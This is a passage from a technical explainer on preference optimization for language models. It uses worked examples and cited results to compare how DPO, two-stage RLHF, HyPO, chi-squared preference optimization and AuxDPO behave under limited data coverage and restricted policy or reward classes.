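The penalty is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives every response a positive probability. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-94}$, the divergence in the example would be about 20. A reference probability of zero also makes the implicit reward of $y_3$ undefined. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adopts the convention that DPO's objective takes its worst possible value for any policy that produces a response the reference excludes. This rules out both three-response constructions. But an ordinary DPO implementation can't apply the convention, because it computes probabilities only for responses in the pairs.

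### Where gradient descent goes

Let $s_y$ be the score, or logit, that a tabular policy stores for response $y$. The DPO loss depends only on $s_w-s_l$, the difference between the chosen and the rejected response's logits. With $h$ for the current difference between their implicit rewards, a gradient step makes the changes

$$s_w \leftarrow s_w+\eta\beta\,\sigma(-h),\qquad s_l \leftarrow s_l-\eta\beta\,\sigma(-h),$$

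and leaves every other logit alone. The winner gains exactly what the loser gives up.

Unseen logits therefore never change, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two unseen responses stays as it was in the reference, so training can't change how likely a good unseen response is relative to a bad one. The sum of the seen logits never changes either. Both facts hold for any step size and any batch of pairs, even if the labels are wrong. They also hold for IPO, because its loss depends on the same difference.

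Now let the reference be uniform, with $N$ seen and $M$ unseen responses and all logits at zero. The seen logits always sum to zero, so Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average) gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{seen}}e^{s_i}\;\ge\;\exp\Big(\frac1N\sum_{\text{seen}}s_i\Big)=1,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\pi(\text{unseen})=\frac{M}{M+\sum_{\text{seen}}e^{s_i}}\;\le\;\frac{M}{M+N}.$$

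The total probability of the unseen responses can't exceed its starting value, and it equals that value only while the logits of the seen responses are all equal. In the simulation, the average probability of an unseen response should have fallen far below its initial 0.002. If $\beta=1$ and DPO learns the seen rewards accurately, the exponentiated logits sum to about 275,000 for the seen responses and 250 for the unseen ones, so the unseen responses' share of the probability would drop from 50% to about 0.1%.

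Such a policy would have an average reward of about 9, roughly the same as $\pi^*$, because the seen half contains plenty of good responses. A tabular policy does much worse when the data lack good responses. If the seen rewards ran from −10 to 0 and the unseen ones from 0 to 10, the same calculation would give DPO an average reward of about −0.6, while $\pi^*$ would still average about 9. Without shared features, DPO fails because it neglects good unseen responses rather than because it promotes bad ones.

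The rise that Song and colleagues plotted must come from some difference between their setup and this one. A non-uniform reference can produce a rise. Suppose it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.7 and an unseen one 0.2. The unseen response's probability climbs to 0.27 as training brings the other two together, returns to 0.2 when they have swapped probabilities, and then keeps falling. The optimiser could also be responsible. Adam, a common choice for neural networks, rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the increase for the chosen response need not match the decrease for the rejected one. However, Song and colleagues describe plain stochastic gradient descent for the linear simulation and present the tabular one as the same experiment without the features.

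The formula they print for the policy offers another explanation. It reads

$$\pi(y)=\frac{w^\top\phi(y)}{\sum_{y'}w^\top\phi(y')},$$

with no exponential. For independent responses this becomes $\pi(y)=w_y/\sum_{y'} w_{y'}$, and the loss depends on $\log w_w-\log w_l$. A gradient step now raises the winner's weight in proportion to $1/w_w$ and lowers the loser's in proportion to $1/w_l$. A response that keeps losing has a small weight, so it loses more than its opponents gain. For small steps, the sum of the squared weights stays constant, instead of the sum of the logits, and this reverses the inequality. From a uniform start, the sum of the seen weights can only fall and the unseen share can only rise. With $\beta=1$ and accurately learned rewards, the average unseen probability would end near 0.003.

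The missing exponential is probably a misprint, because Song and colleagues call these policies softmax policies and note that the implicit reward is linear in the features, which is true only with the exponential. If their code also omitted the exponential, that would explain the plot. Either way, the rise isn't a general property of tabular DPO.

The derivation also applies to Xu and colleagues' example. From the reference (0.5, 0.5, 0), gradient descent on logits never gives $y_3$ any probability and moves towards (1, 0, 0), the policy that PPO finds. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the loss, but tabular training doesn't reach it. To test their theorem, Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using a few pairs for each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23, although it was not the best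 response to its prompt. This probably happened because such a network uses the same output weights for a response on every prompt, so comparisons on one prompt can change the response's probability on another. The explicit reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, still gave them low probabilities.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues turn the freedom of the loss into a comparison between DPO and two-stage RLHF. They measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, on the assumption that the pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every prompt, every response and every policy $\pi$. If global coverage holds, and if the squared error of DPO's implicit reward averages at most $\varepsilon$ under the reference, then

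$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The proof bounds the shortfall by the reward error on responses from $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. The comparisons limit that error only on responses from the reference policy, and it can grow by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ on responses from the other two. The theorem also assumes a small $\varepsilon$, which may never be achieved if the policy class cannot express the reward.

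"Every policy" includes the one that always gives the reference's least likely response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, which is 500 in the simulation and about $10^{94}$ for twenty-token replies.

For two-stage RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the explicit reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective then satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2R'/\beta$, so the reference has to cover only the policies within that distance, a set they call a KL ball. The shortfall is $O(C_{\mathrm{kl}}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $C_{\mathrm{kl}}$ is the largest ratio that any policy in the ball attains and $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error. $C_{\mathrm{kl}}$ can't exceed $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, so the guarantee for RLHF is never weaker.

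It need not be much stronger. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ball has radius 20 and contains policies that give a 10% probability to a response whose reference probability is about $10^{-88}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially and assume that $C_{\mathrm{kl}}$ is reasonably small. A direct calculation gives a better bound for RLHF. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, so its ratio to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can't exceed $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or about 485 million here. This bound is large, but it doesn't grow with the number of responses.

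The comparison depends on the bounded reward model. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score. They consider the bound realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits the log ratios of a DPO policy. They also prove that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if its policy class excluded every policy outside the KL ball. DPO therefore needs global coverage because its policy class does not limit how far a policy can move from the reference.

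### A KL penalty on fresh samples

It is infeasible to check every setting of a language model's weights and discard those outside the ball, so Song and colleagues offer Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a practical substitute. HyPO adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the DPO loss and estimates this term from responses that the current policy generates during training. Generating these responses means the method is no longer purely offline, although they need no labels or reward model.

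They compared it with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data, using two sizes of Pythia and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On the smaller model, the win rates of both methods have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the evidence is weaker than on the larger model. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO, and its win rates were still below published results for PPO. HyPO also did better than DPO when Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned for general chat, but there it had an additional length penalty, which confounds the comparison.

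The KL term breaks the tie between policies with equal DPO loss. In the example with responses A, B and C, the three tied policies have divergences of 0.13, 0.23 and 1.31, so HyPO would reject the one that gives C a probability of 0.94. Among all policies with the same ratio of A's probability to B's, the divergence is smallest when C has a probability of 0.217, slightly above its reference value of 0.20.

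This small increase reflects a general rule. For a tabular policy with fixed ratios among the seen responses, the KL divergence is smallest when each unseen response has an implicit reward equal to the average implicit reward of the seen responses, weighted by how often the policy produces them. The KL penalty prevents extreme departures from the reference, but in effect it treats an untested response as being as good as the policy's typical tested one. In the simulation with 500 responses, with $\beta=1$, accurately learned rewards and a very small $\lambda$, the best HyPO solution would give the unseen half about 88% of the probability and score about 1 point on average, against 9 for plain gradient descent on the DPO loss.

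### An offline method that discounts untested responses

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty for this purpose, and they replace it without adding any sampling. Their method, $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization ($\chi$PO), keeps the DPO loss but changes how it computes the implicit reward. With $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, DPO uses $\beta\log z$ and $\chi$PO uses

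$$\beta\,(z+\log z).$$

The extra $z$ comes from adding a $\chi^2$-divergence to the KL penalty in the original objective. This divergence is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ under the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that it limits how much larger the reward error can be on another policy's responses than on the reference's. The added penalty therefore discourages policies that rely on poorly tested rewards.

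In the optimal policy, $z$ now grows roughly in proportion to the reward, whereas it grows exponentially under a KL penalty alone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the largest possible ratio is on the order of 11 for $\chi$PO and 22,000 for DPO.

They illustrate the difference with four responses and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives $a_0$ a probability of 1/2, $a_1$ and $a_2$ a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ the rest. The policy class comes from two candidate reward functions. Both assign 1/2 to $a_0$ and 0 to $a_3$, but one assigns 1 to $a_1$ and 0 to $a_2$, and the other reverses these. Suppose $a_1$ is the good response. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. The policies for $\beta=0.1$ are shown below, along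 with an idealised tabular DPO policy that has learned the gap between $a_0$ and $a_3$ exactly.

| Policy | $a_0$ | $a_1$ (best) | $a_2$ (bad) | $a_3$ (bad) | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, two reward functions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| $\chi$PO, two reward functions | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| DPO, tabular | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

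DPO with the restricted class lowers the probability of both responses in the data and moves nearly all of the probability to a bad response outside the data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to function approximation, and the tabular row supports their explanation. The data can't determine which of the two functions in the class is right, but DPO uses the one it selects as if they could. Misspecification isn't the cause, because the class contains the true reward. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, also fails on this construction.

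The example is a worst case. If training had settled on the right function, DPO would have earned 0.97. If the function were chosen by coin toss, DPO would average 0.50, the same as the tabular policy. $\chi$PO protects against the bad outcome.

Their main theorem makes this protection general. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, pairs sampled from the reference, and a policy class that contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that any two implicit rewards for the same prompt differ by at most $V_{\max}$. Then, for any comparison policy $\pi_c$ and a suitable $\beta$, the expected reward of $\chi$PO's policy falls short of that of $\pi_c$ by at most a constant times

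$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi_c}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\!\left[\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The only coverage constant is that of $\pi_c$ itself. The suitable $\beta$ depends on this constant, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best value from data.

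In their experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia 1B on the Reddit summarisation data with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

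The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the difference is within the noise. The advantage of $\chi$PO appears with longer training or a weaker penalty, which let the policy move further from the reference.

### Whether global coverage is necessary

Song and colleagues state that offline contrastive methods need global coverage to converge to the optimal policy. $\chi$PO trains on fixed pairs with a contrastive loss and generates no samples, yet its guarantee needs coverage only of the policy it is compared against. This contradicts their conjecture that the claim holds for offline contrastive methods in general. Their proof for DPO is still valid, but it concerns the worst minimiser in an unrestricted policy class.

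The new link function doesn't remove this freedom by itself. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities minimises both the DPO and the $\chi$PO loss on pairs of $y_1$ and $y_2$, whatever probability it gives $y_3$. Excluding the bad minimisers also requires a limit on implicit rewards. If implicit rewards may differ by at most 2 and $\beta=0.1$, a DPO policy can still give $y_3$ a probability of 99.8%, because its ratio to the reference can be $e^{20}$ times that of $y_1$, whereas under $\chi$PO the same limit keeps the probability of $y_3$ below about 0.002%.

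Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this limit makes every policy in the class well covered, which might seem to assume the conclusion. They answer that the optimal policy under their penalty already satisfies the limit, so discarding the policies that violate it loses nothing. DPO can't use such a limit because any class that contains DPO's optimal policy must allow exponentially large ratios.

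The two guarantees also apply to different objectives. Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward, which is why their objective can reach minus infinity, while Huang and colleagues count only the reward. Competing with a covered policy is also a weaker goal than finding the best response. If a policy always gives the same response, $C^{\pi_c}$ is one divided by that response's reference probability. If the reference produces the best response once in a million samples, the bound requires about a million times as many comparisons as for a response the reference always gives.

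## Three responses with one parameter: a policy class that cannot express the reward

In the failures described so far, either the comparisons left something out or several policies had the same loss. Proposition 3 of Gopalan and colleagues removes both causes. Judges compare every pair of responses arbitrarily many times, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the DPO loss has a single minimum. The policy at that minimum can still earn less reward than the reference policy because the policy class has too few parameters.

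The example has no prompt and three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each changes no comparison, so the calculations below use 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

The reference has $\theta=0$, which gives each response a probability of 1/3 and an average reward of 1.

Suppose $\theta$ controls formality, and responses 1, 2 and 3 are a formal reply, a casual reply and a bland reply in between. Judges like the casual reply best and the bland one least. Raising $\theta$ makes the formal reply more likely and the casual one less likely. The probability of the bland reply always lies between the other two, so no value of $\theta$ can make both the formal and the casual reply more likely than the bland one. A tabular policy could, and with $\beta=1$ it would reach probabilities of (0.24,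 0.67, 0.09) and an average reward of 1.58.

### The nearest reward the class can express

Let $h=\beta\theta$. The implicit rewards of the three responses are $(h,-h,0)$ plus a constant, so all three reward gaps depend on $h$. Matching the judges requires $h=-0.5$ for responses 1 and 2, $h=1$ for responses 1 and 3, and $h=-2$ for responses 2 and 3.

DPO settles this conflict by weighing the pairs. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$, $\hat p_{ij}(h)$ the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between them. The expected DPO loss on a pair is the KL divergence from $\hat p_{ij}$ to $p_{ij}$ plus a term for the randomness of the judges' choices, which training can't change. DPO therefore minimises

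$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}(h)\big).$$

Gopalan and colleagues prove this for any policy class and describe it as a projection, in which DPO finds the expressible reward closest to the true one. Which reward is closest depends on how often judges compared each pair. If the class contains the true reward, the distance can be zero and the counts affect only the sampling error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work proving that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the class does not contain the true reward, the reward DPO finds changes with the counts, however much data there is.

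### What the pair counts decide

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives an equation for $h$:

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2h)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(h)\big]=n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-h)\big].$$

The solution is the same for every $\beta$, and $\theta$ is this solution divided by $\beta$. The policies below use $\beta=1$.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | $\beta\theta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
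|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Only 1–2 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Only 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Only 2–3 | −2.00 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 50, 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The last two rows agree with the synthetic experiments of Gopalan and colleagues. With equal counts, DPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction. When comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate, $\theta$ turns positive, the best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls. A larger $\beta$ makes the fall smaller but does not reverse it. With $\beta=4$, the same counts give $\theta=0.1$ and an average reward of about 0.97.

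None of the labels are misleading. Response 1 is better than response 3, and judges prefer it 73% of the time. But the policy can favour response 1 over response 3 only by raising $\theta$, which also makes response 2 less likely. If comparisons of 1–2 and 2–3 are equally frequent, DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction once comparisons of 1–3 are more than about 3.6 times as frequent as either.

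This is worse than the earlier cases where both responses became less likely, because here response 2 loses probability to the inferior response 1.

Changing the loss doesn't help much. With counts of 5, 50 and 5, Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant with a penalty that encourages a high likelihood for chosen responses, both end at $\theta=0.10$. IPO's squared loss with $\tau=1$ reproduces this value, and also the −0.10 that they report for IPO with equal counts. IPO takes a smaller step than DPO, but the counts determine the direction of both.

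### Where two-stage RLHF goes

Two-stage RLHF optimises average reward directly, so the pair counts matter only while it learns the reward. Suppose it has learned the true reward. For large $\beta$ the best policy lies close to the reference, where a straight line approximates the average reward and a parabola approximates the KL divergence:

$$J(\theta)\approx 1-\frac{\theta}{3}-\frac{\beta\theta^2}{3}.$$

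The maximum is at $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$, or $\beta\theta=-0.5$. The approximation is good at $\beta=10$, where the exact value of $\beta\theta$ is about −0.53, and poor at $\beta=1$, where it is about −1.

For a general policy class, Gopalan and colleagues obtain

$$\theta^*=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta F^{\dagger}A\,r^*.$$

Here $r^*$ lists the rewards of all responses. The matrix $A$ has one column per response, equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so $Ar^*$ is the gradient of the average reward. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes as the parameters move, and $\dagger$ again marks a generalised inverse. This update is a natural policy gradient step. Exact two-stage RLHF can't reduce the average reward if its reward model is right, because the reference policy is always an option.

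This advantage appears only if the reward model is more expressive than the policy. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form $(h,-h,0)$, it would learn $h=0.40$ from the counts of 5, 50 and 5, and RLHF would return the same policy as DPO.

The formula also shows when DPO and RLHF agree. Locally, RLHF fits the reward by least squares, weighting each response by its reference probability, while DPO fits it by logistic regression, weighting each pair by its count. The two fits are nearly the same if both responses in a pair are sampled independently from the reference and the reward gaps are small. With a uniform reference, this sampling makes all pairs equally frequent, and the two fits give −0.43 and −0.5.

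But DPO with equal counts can also lower the average reward. A reference with $\theta=2$ gives the responses probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12 and has an average reward of 0.90. Response 2 is now so rare that a small step gains more by moving probability from response 3 to response 1, so the local RLHF solution raises $\theta$ by $0.44/\beta$. DPO with equal counts instead lowers $\theta$ by $0.43/\beta$, and with $\beta=1$ the average reward falls to 0.87. If the pairs come from this reference, DPO raises $\theta$ by $0.43/\beta$, and the average reward rises to 0.93, again with $\beta=1$.

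The failure in Proposition 3 therefore requires both a restricted class and a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference. Gopalan and colleagues introduce their setting with pairs sampled from the reference, but then treat the counts as fixed in advance, and a uniform reference would be very unlikely to produce counts of 5, 50 and 5. The mismatch is still realistic, since in one of their experiments each pair consists of the correct option and an incorrect option from a multiple-choice question, neither of which the model wrote.

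### Full coverage and an unreachable reward

The uniform reference gives every response a probability of 1/3, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. The global coverage condition of Song and colleagues therefore holds with $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=3$. Gopalan and colleagues conclude from this that global coverage does not guarantee that DPO converges to the optimal policy.

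This is correct as a statement about coverage alone. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, which also assumes that DPO's implicit reward has a small mean squared error on responses from the reference. This policy class can't satisfy that assumption. Its best approximation to the rewards (1, 2, 0), after adding a constant, is (0.5, 1.5, 1), which has a mean squared error of 0.5. The policy that DPO learns from the counts of 5, 50 and 5 has an error of 1.04.

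With that error, the inequality in their proof allows a shortfall of up to 4.3 in KL-penalised reward. With $\beta=1$, the actual shortfall is 0.46 relative to the best tabular policy. The bound holds but is too loose to be useful, since the rewards themselves differ by at most 2.

Gopalan and colleagues object more effectively that DPO may never produce the policy on which Song and colleagues' three-response counterexample relies. The example from Gopalan and colleagues avoids this weakness because its loss has one minimum, which any adequate optimiser will find.

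### Auxiliary variables for what the policy cannot express

The remedy, AuxDPO, starts from the local formula for RLHF. This formula depends on the reward only through $Ar^*$, so adding any vector $\delta$ in the null space of $A$ ($A\delta=0$) to the rewards leaves the RLHF policy unchanged.

In the example, $A=\tfrac13(1,-1,0)$, and its null space contains every $\delta$ with $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The true reward splits into a part that the policy can express and a part in the null space:

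$$(1,2,0)=-\tfrac12\,(1,-1,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The second part is that the formal and casual replies are both better than the bland one. The policy has no parameter for this, and to first order it doesn't affect the best $\theta$. DPO still has to fit it using $\theta$, which is why many comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up.

AuxDPO adds a trainable offset $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward during training. The policy and the offsets together can represent any reward, so they can fit all three gaps exactly, and the counts no longer matter once there is enough data. The gap between responses 1 and 3 requires $h+\delta_1-\delta_3=1$, and the gap between 2 and 3 requires $-h+\delta_2-\delta_3=2$. Since $\delta_1=\delta_2$, subtracting the second equation from the first gives $h=-0.5$. Gopalan and colleagues report $\theta=-0.50$ and an average reward of 1.20 for both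 sets of counts. At the $\beta=1$ they used, exact RLHF would reach a $\theta$ of about −1 and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves $\theta$ about half as far.

A language model has far too many possible responses for a complete list of offsets. The practical version keeps offsets only for the $2n$ responses in the $n$ training pairs and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w^i)-\hat r_\theta(y_l^i)+\delta_w^i-\delta_l^i\big)+\lambda\left\|\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_w^i\,g_w^i+\delta_l^i\,g_l^i\big)\right\|^2.$$

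Here $g_w^i$ and $g_l^i$ are the gradients of the reference model's log-probability for the two responses. The penalty is zero when the gradients, weighted by their offsets, cancel out. For models with few trainable parameters, Gopalan and colleagues can compute the null space and restrict the offsets to it exactly. For large models, they apply the penalty to one batch at a time. On an 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO. The finished policy doesn't need the offsets.

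### Results on three language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, which contains prompts with better and worse responses, and on MMLU-Pro, which contains exam questions with ten options. They converted the MMLU-Pro questions into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the rest. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

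The main metric is pair-ranking accuracy, which is how often the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in this accuracy relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO, in domain | AuxDPO, in domain | DPO, out of domain | AuxDPO, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
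| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beats DPO in all twelve comparisons, and the largest differences are out of domain on RewardBench 2. IPO beats AuxDPO in one case, Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro out of domain, with a gain of 14.6%.

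Accuracy on generated answers is more informative than ranking accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before preference training. In-domain training raised this to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to only 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, and DPO lowered scores in several subjects. In history, for example, the score fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

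These improvements are sizeable, but the main results don't include the spread across training runs. They also lack a two-stage RLHF baseline, so they can't be used to check the theory's prediction that AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF policy.

### One parameter and eight billion

A second parameter would completely fix the problem in the three-response example, so the example matters for language models only if they have a similar shortage of parameters. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that they do, because even 7 or 13 billion parameters are few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses that a reward function must score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, instead expect the gap in expressiveness to be small for overparameterised networks. They assume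 this without measuring the gap, which they define only on the pairs in the dataset.

That difference in scope explains most of the disagreement. In the example, the pairs compete because three reward gaps depend on one parameter. A language model has many more parameters than there are training pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues note. The version of UltraFeedback they describe has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 responses, and even Qwen3 0.6B has almost 900 parameters per response.

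Under the linear approximation, each response contributes one gradient vector. If these vectors are linearly independent, changing the weights can give the training responses any combination of implicit rewards. The policy class can then fit every comparison without trading one off against another, whatever the counts. How the fitted policy treats unseen responses remains open.

AuxDPO reduces to DPO under the same condition, because when the gradient vectors are independent, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint. Gopalan and colleagues guard against this "trivial solution" in large models with a term that rewards larger offsets. But this term can push offsets outside the null space, where the theory doesn't apply. The gains on language models may therefore have another cause, such as offsets that absorb part of the error on unusual pairs. The penalty does contribute, since reducing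 $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 with Llama 3.2 1B on in-domain MMLU-Pro cut the gain to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's.

Fitting the training pairs doesn't make the true reward realisable over all prompts and responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the loss due to a limited class can become arbitrarily small as a network grows, if the best score function is smooth, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With inputs of dimension $d$, the bound shrinks at best like $(\text{depth} \times \text{width})^{-4/d}$. For $d=100$, halving the bound requires a product of depth and width about 34 million times as large. This is an upper bound, so real networks may do much better. The result is for networks that score whole responses and reweight the reference, whereas a language model must build its probabilities token by token.

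The paper distinguishes this limit from one that a larger model cannot remove. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces their choices, so neither a tabular policy nor an explicit reward model can fit them. The three-response example has no such cycle, so its failure comes entirely from the policy class.

Even a policy class that can express the right answer may behave like a smaller one during a short training run. Suppose two kinds of comparison have feature differences $[1,0]$ and $[1,0.1]$, and the true reward gaps are 1 and −1. Weights of $[1,-20]$ fit both. Gradient descent moves the second weight slowly because its feature differs so little. Until that weight is large in magnitude, the predicted gaps for both kinds depend mostly on the first weight, and the more frequent kind determines which way the first weight moves, as in the example with one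 parameter.

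## Larger and smaller policies: experiments that vary capacity

DPO trains only a policy, so only its policy class can be too small. Two-stage RLHF also trains a reward model, whose class can be too small as well. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) compares the methods in four cases, defined by whether the policy class contains the best policy $\pi^*$ and whether the reward class contains the true reward $r^*$. It first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that any error comes from the model classes.

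### Which method wins in each case

We can calculate all four cases using the earlier example of three responses worth 1, 2 and 0. The adequate class is tabular and the inadequate one has a single parameter, so an inadequate reward model can only give scores of the form $(h,-h,0)$. The reference is uniform, $\beta$ is 1, and judges compare every pair equally often. The last column shows online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy, has a judge label them, and takes DPO steps on them.

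| Policy class | Reward class | DPO, average reward | Two-stage RLHF | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Inadequate | Adequate | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Adequate | Inadequate | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

If both classes are adequate, all the methods reach $\pi^*$.

When the policy class is inadequate but the reward class is not, RLHF has an advantage over DPO. Its second stage uses the correct reward function and searches the policy class for the policy with the highest KL-penalised reward, so no other method can find a better policy in that class. DPO instead selects the policy whose implicit reward is closest to the true one.

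If only the reward class is inadequate, DPO wins. It never uses the reward model, whereas RLHF perfectly optimises the wrong reward.

If the reward and policy classes are both inadequate but match, DPO and RLHF return the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both methods, in their example because the current policy, rather than a fixed dataset, determines how often each pair appears. If the classes are inadequate in different ways, either DPO or RLHF can perform better, depending on which class's limitations reduce performance more.

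### Fresh pairs do not repair the policy class

Online DPO recovers most of the lost reward when only the policy is inadequate, but it still trails RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove that such a gap can occur, so sampling new pairs does not always make up for a policy class that is too small. The difference in the example is only about 0.002 once the KL penalty is subtracted, but it becomes large if one response is terrible.

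The same one-parameter policy again chooses among a formal, a casual and a bland reply. The bland reply is now worth 0, the formal one −2 and the casual one −20, perhaps because it is offensive. The policy can avoid the casual reply only by producing the formal one more often.

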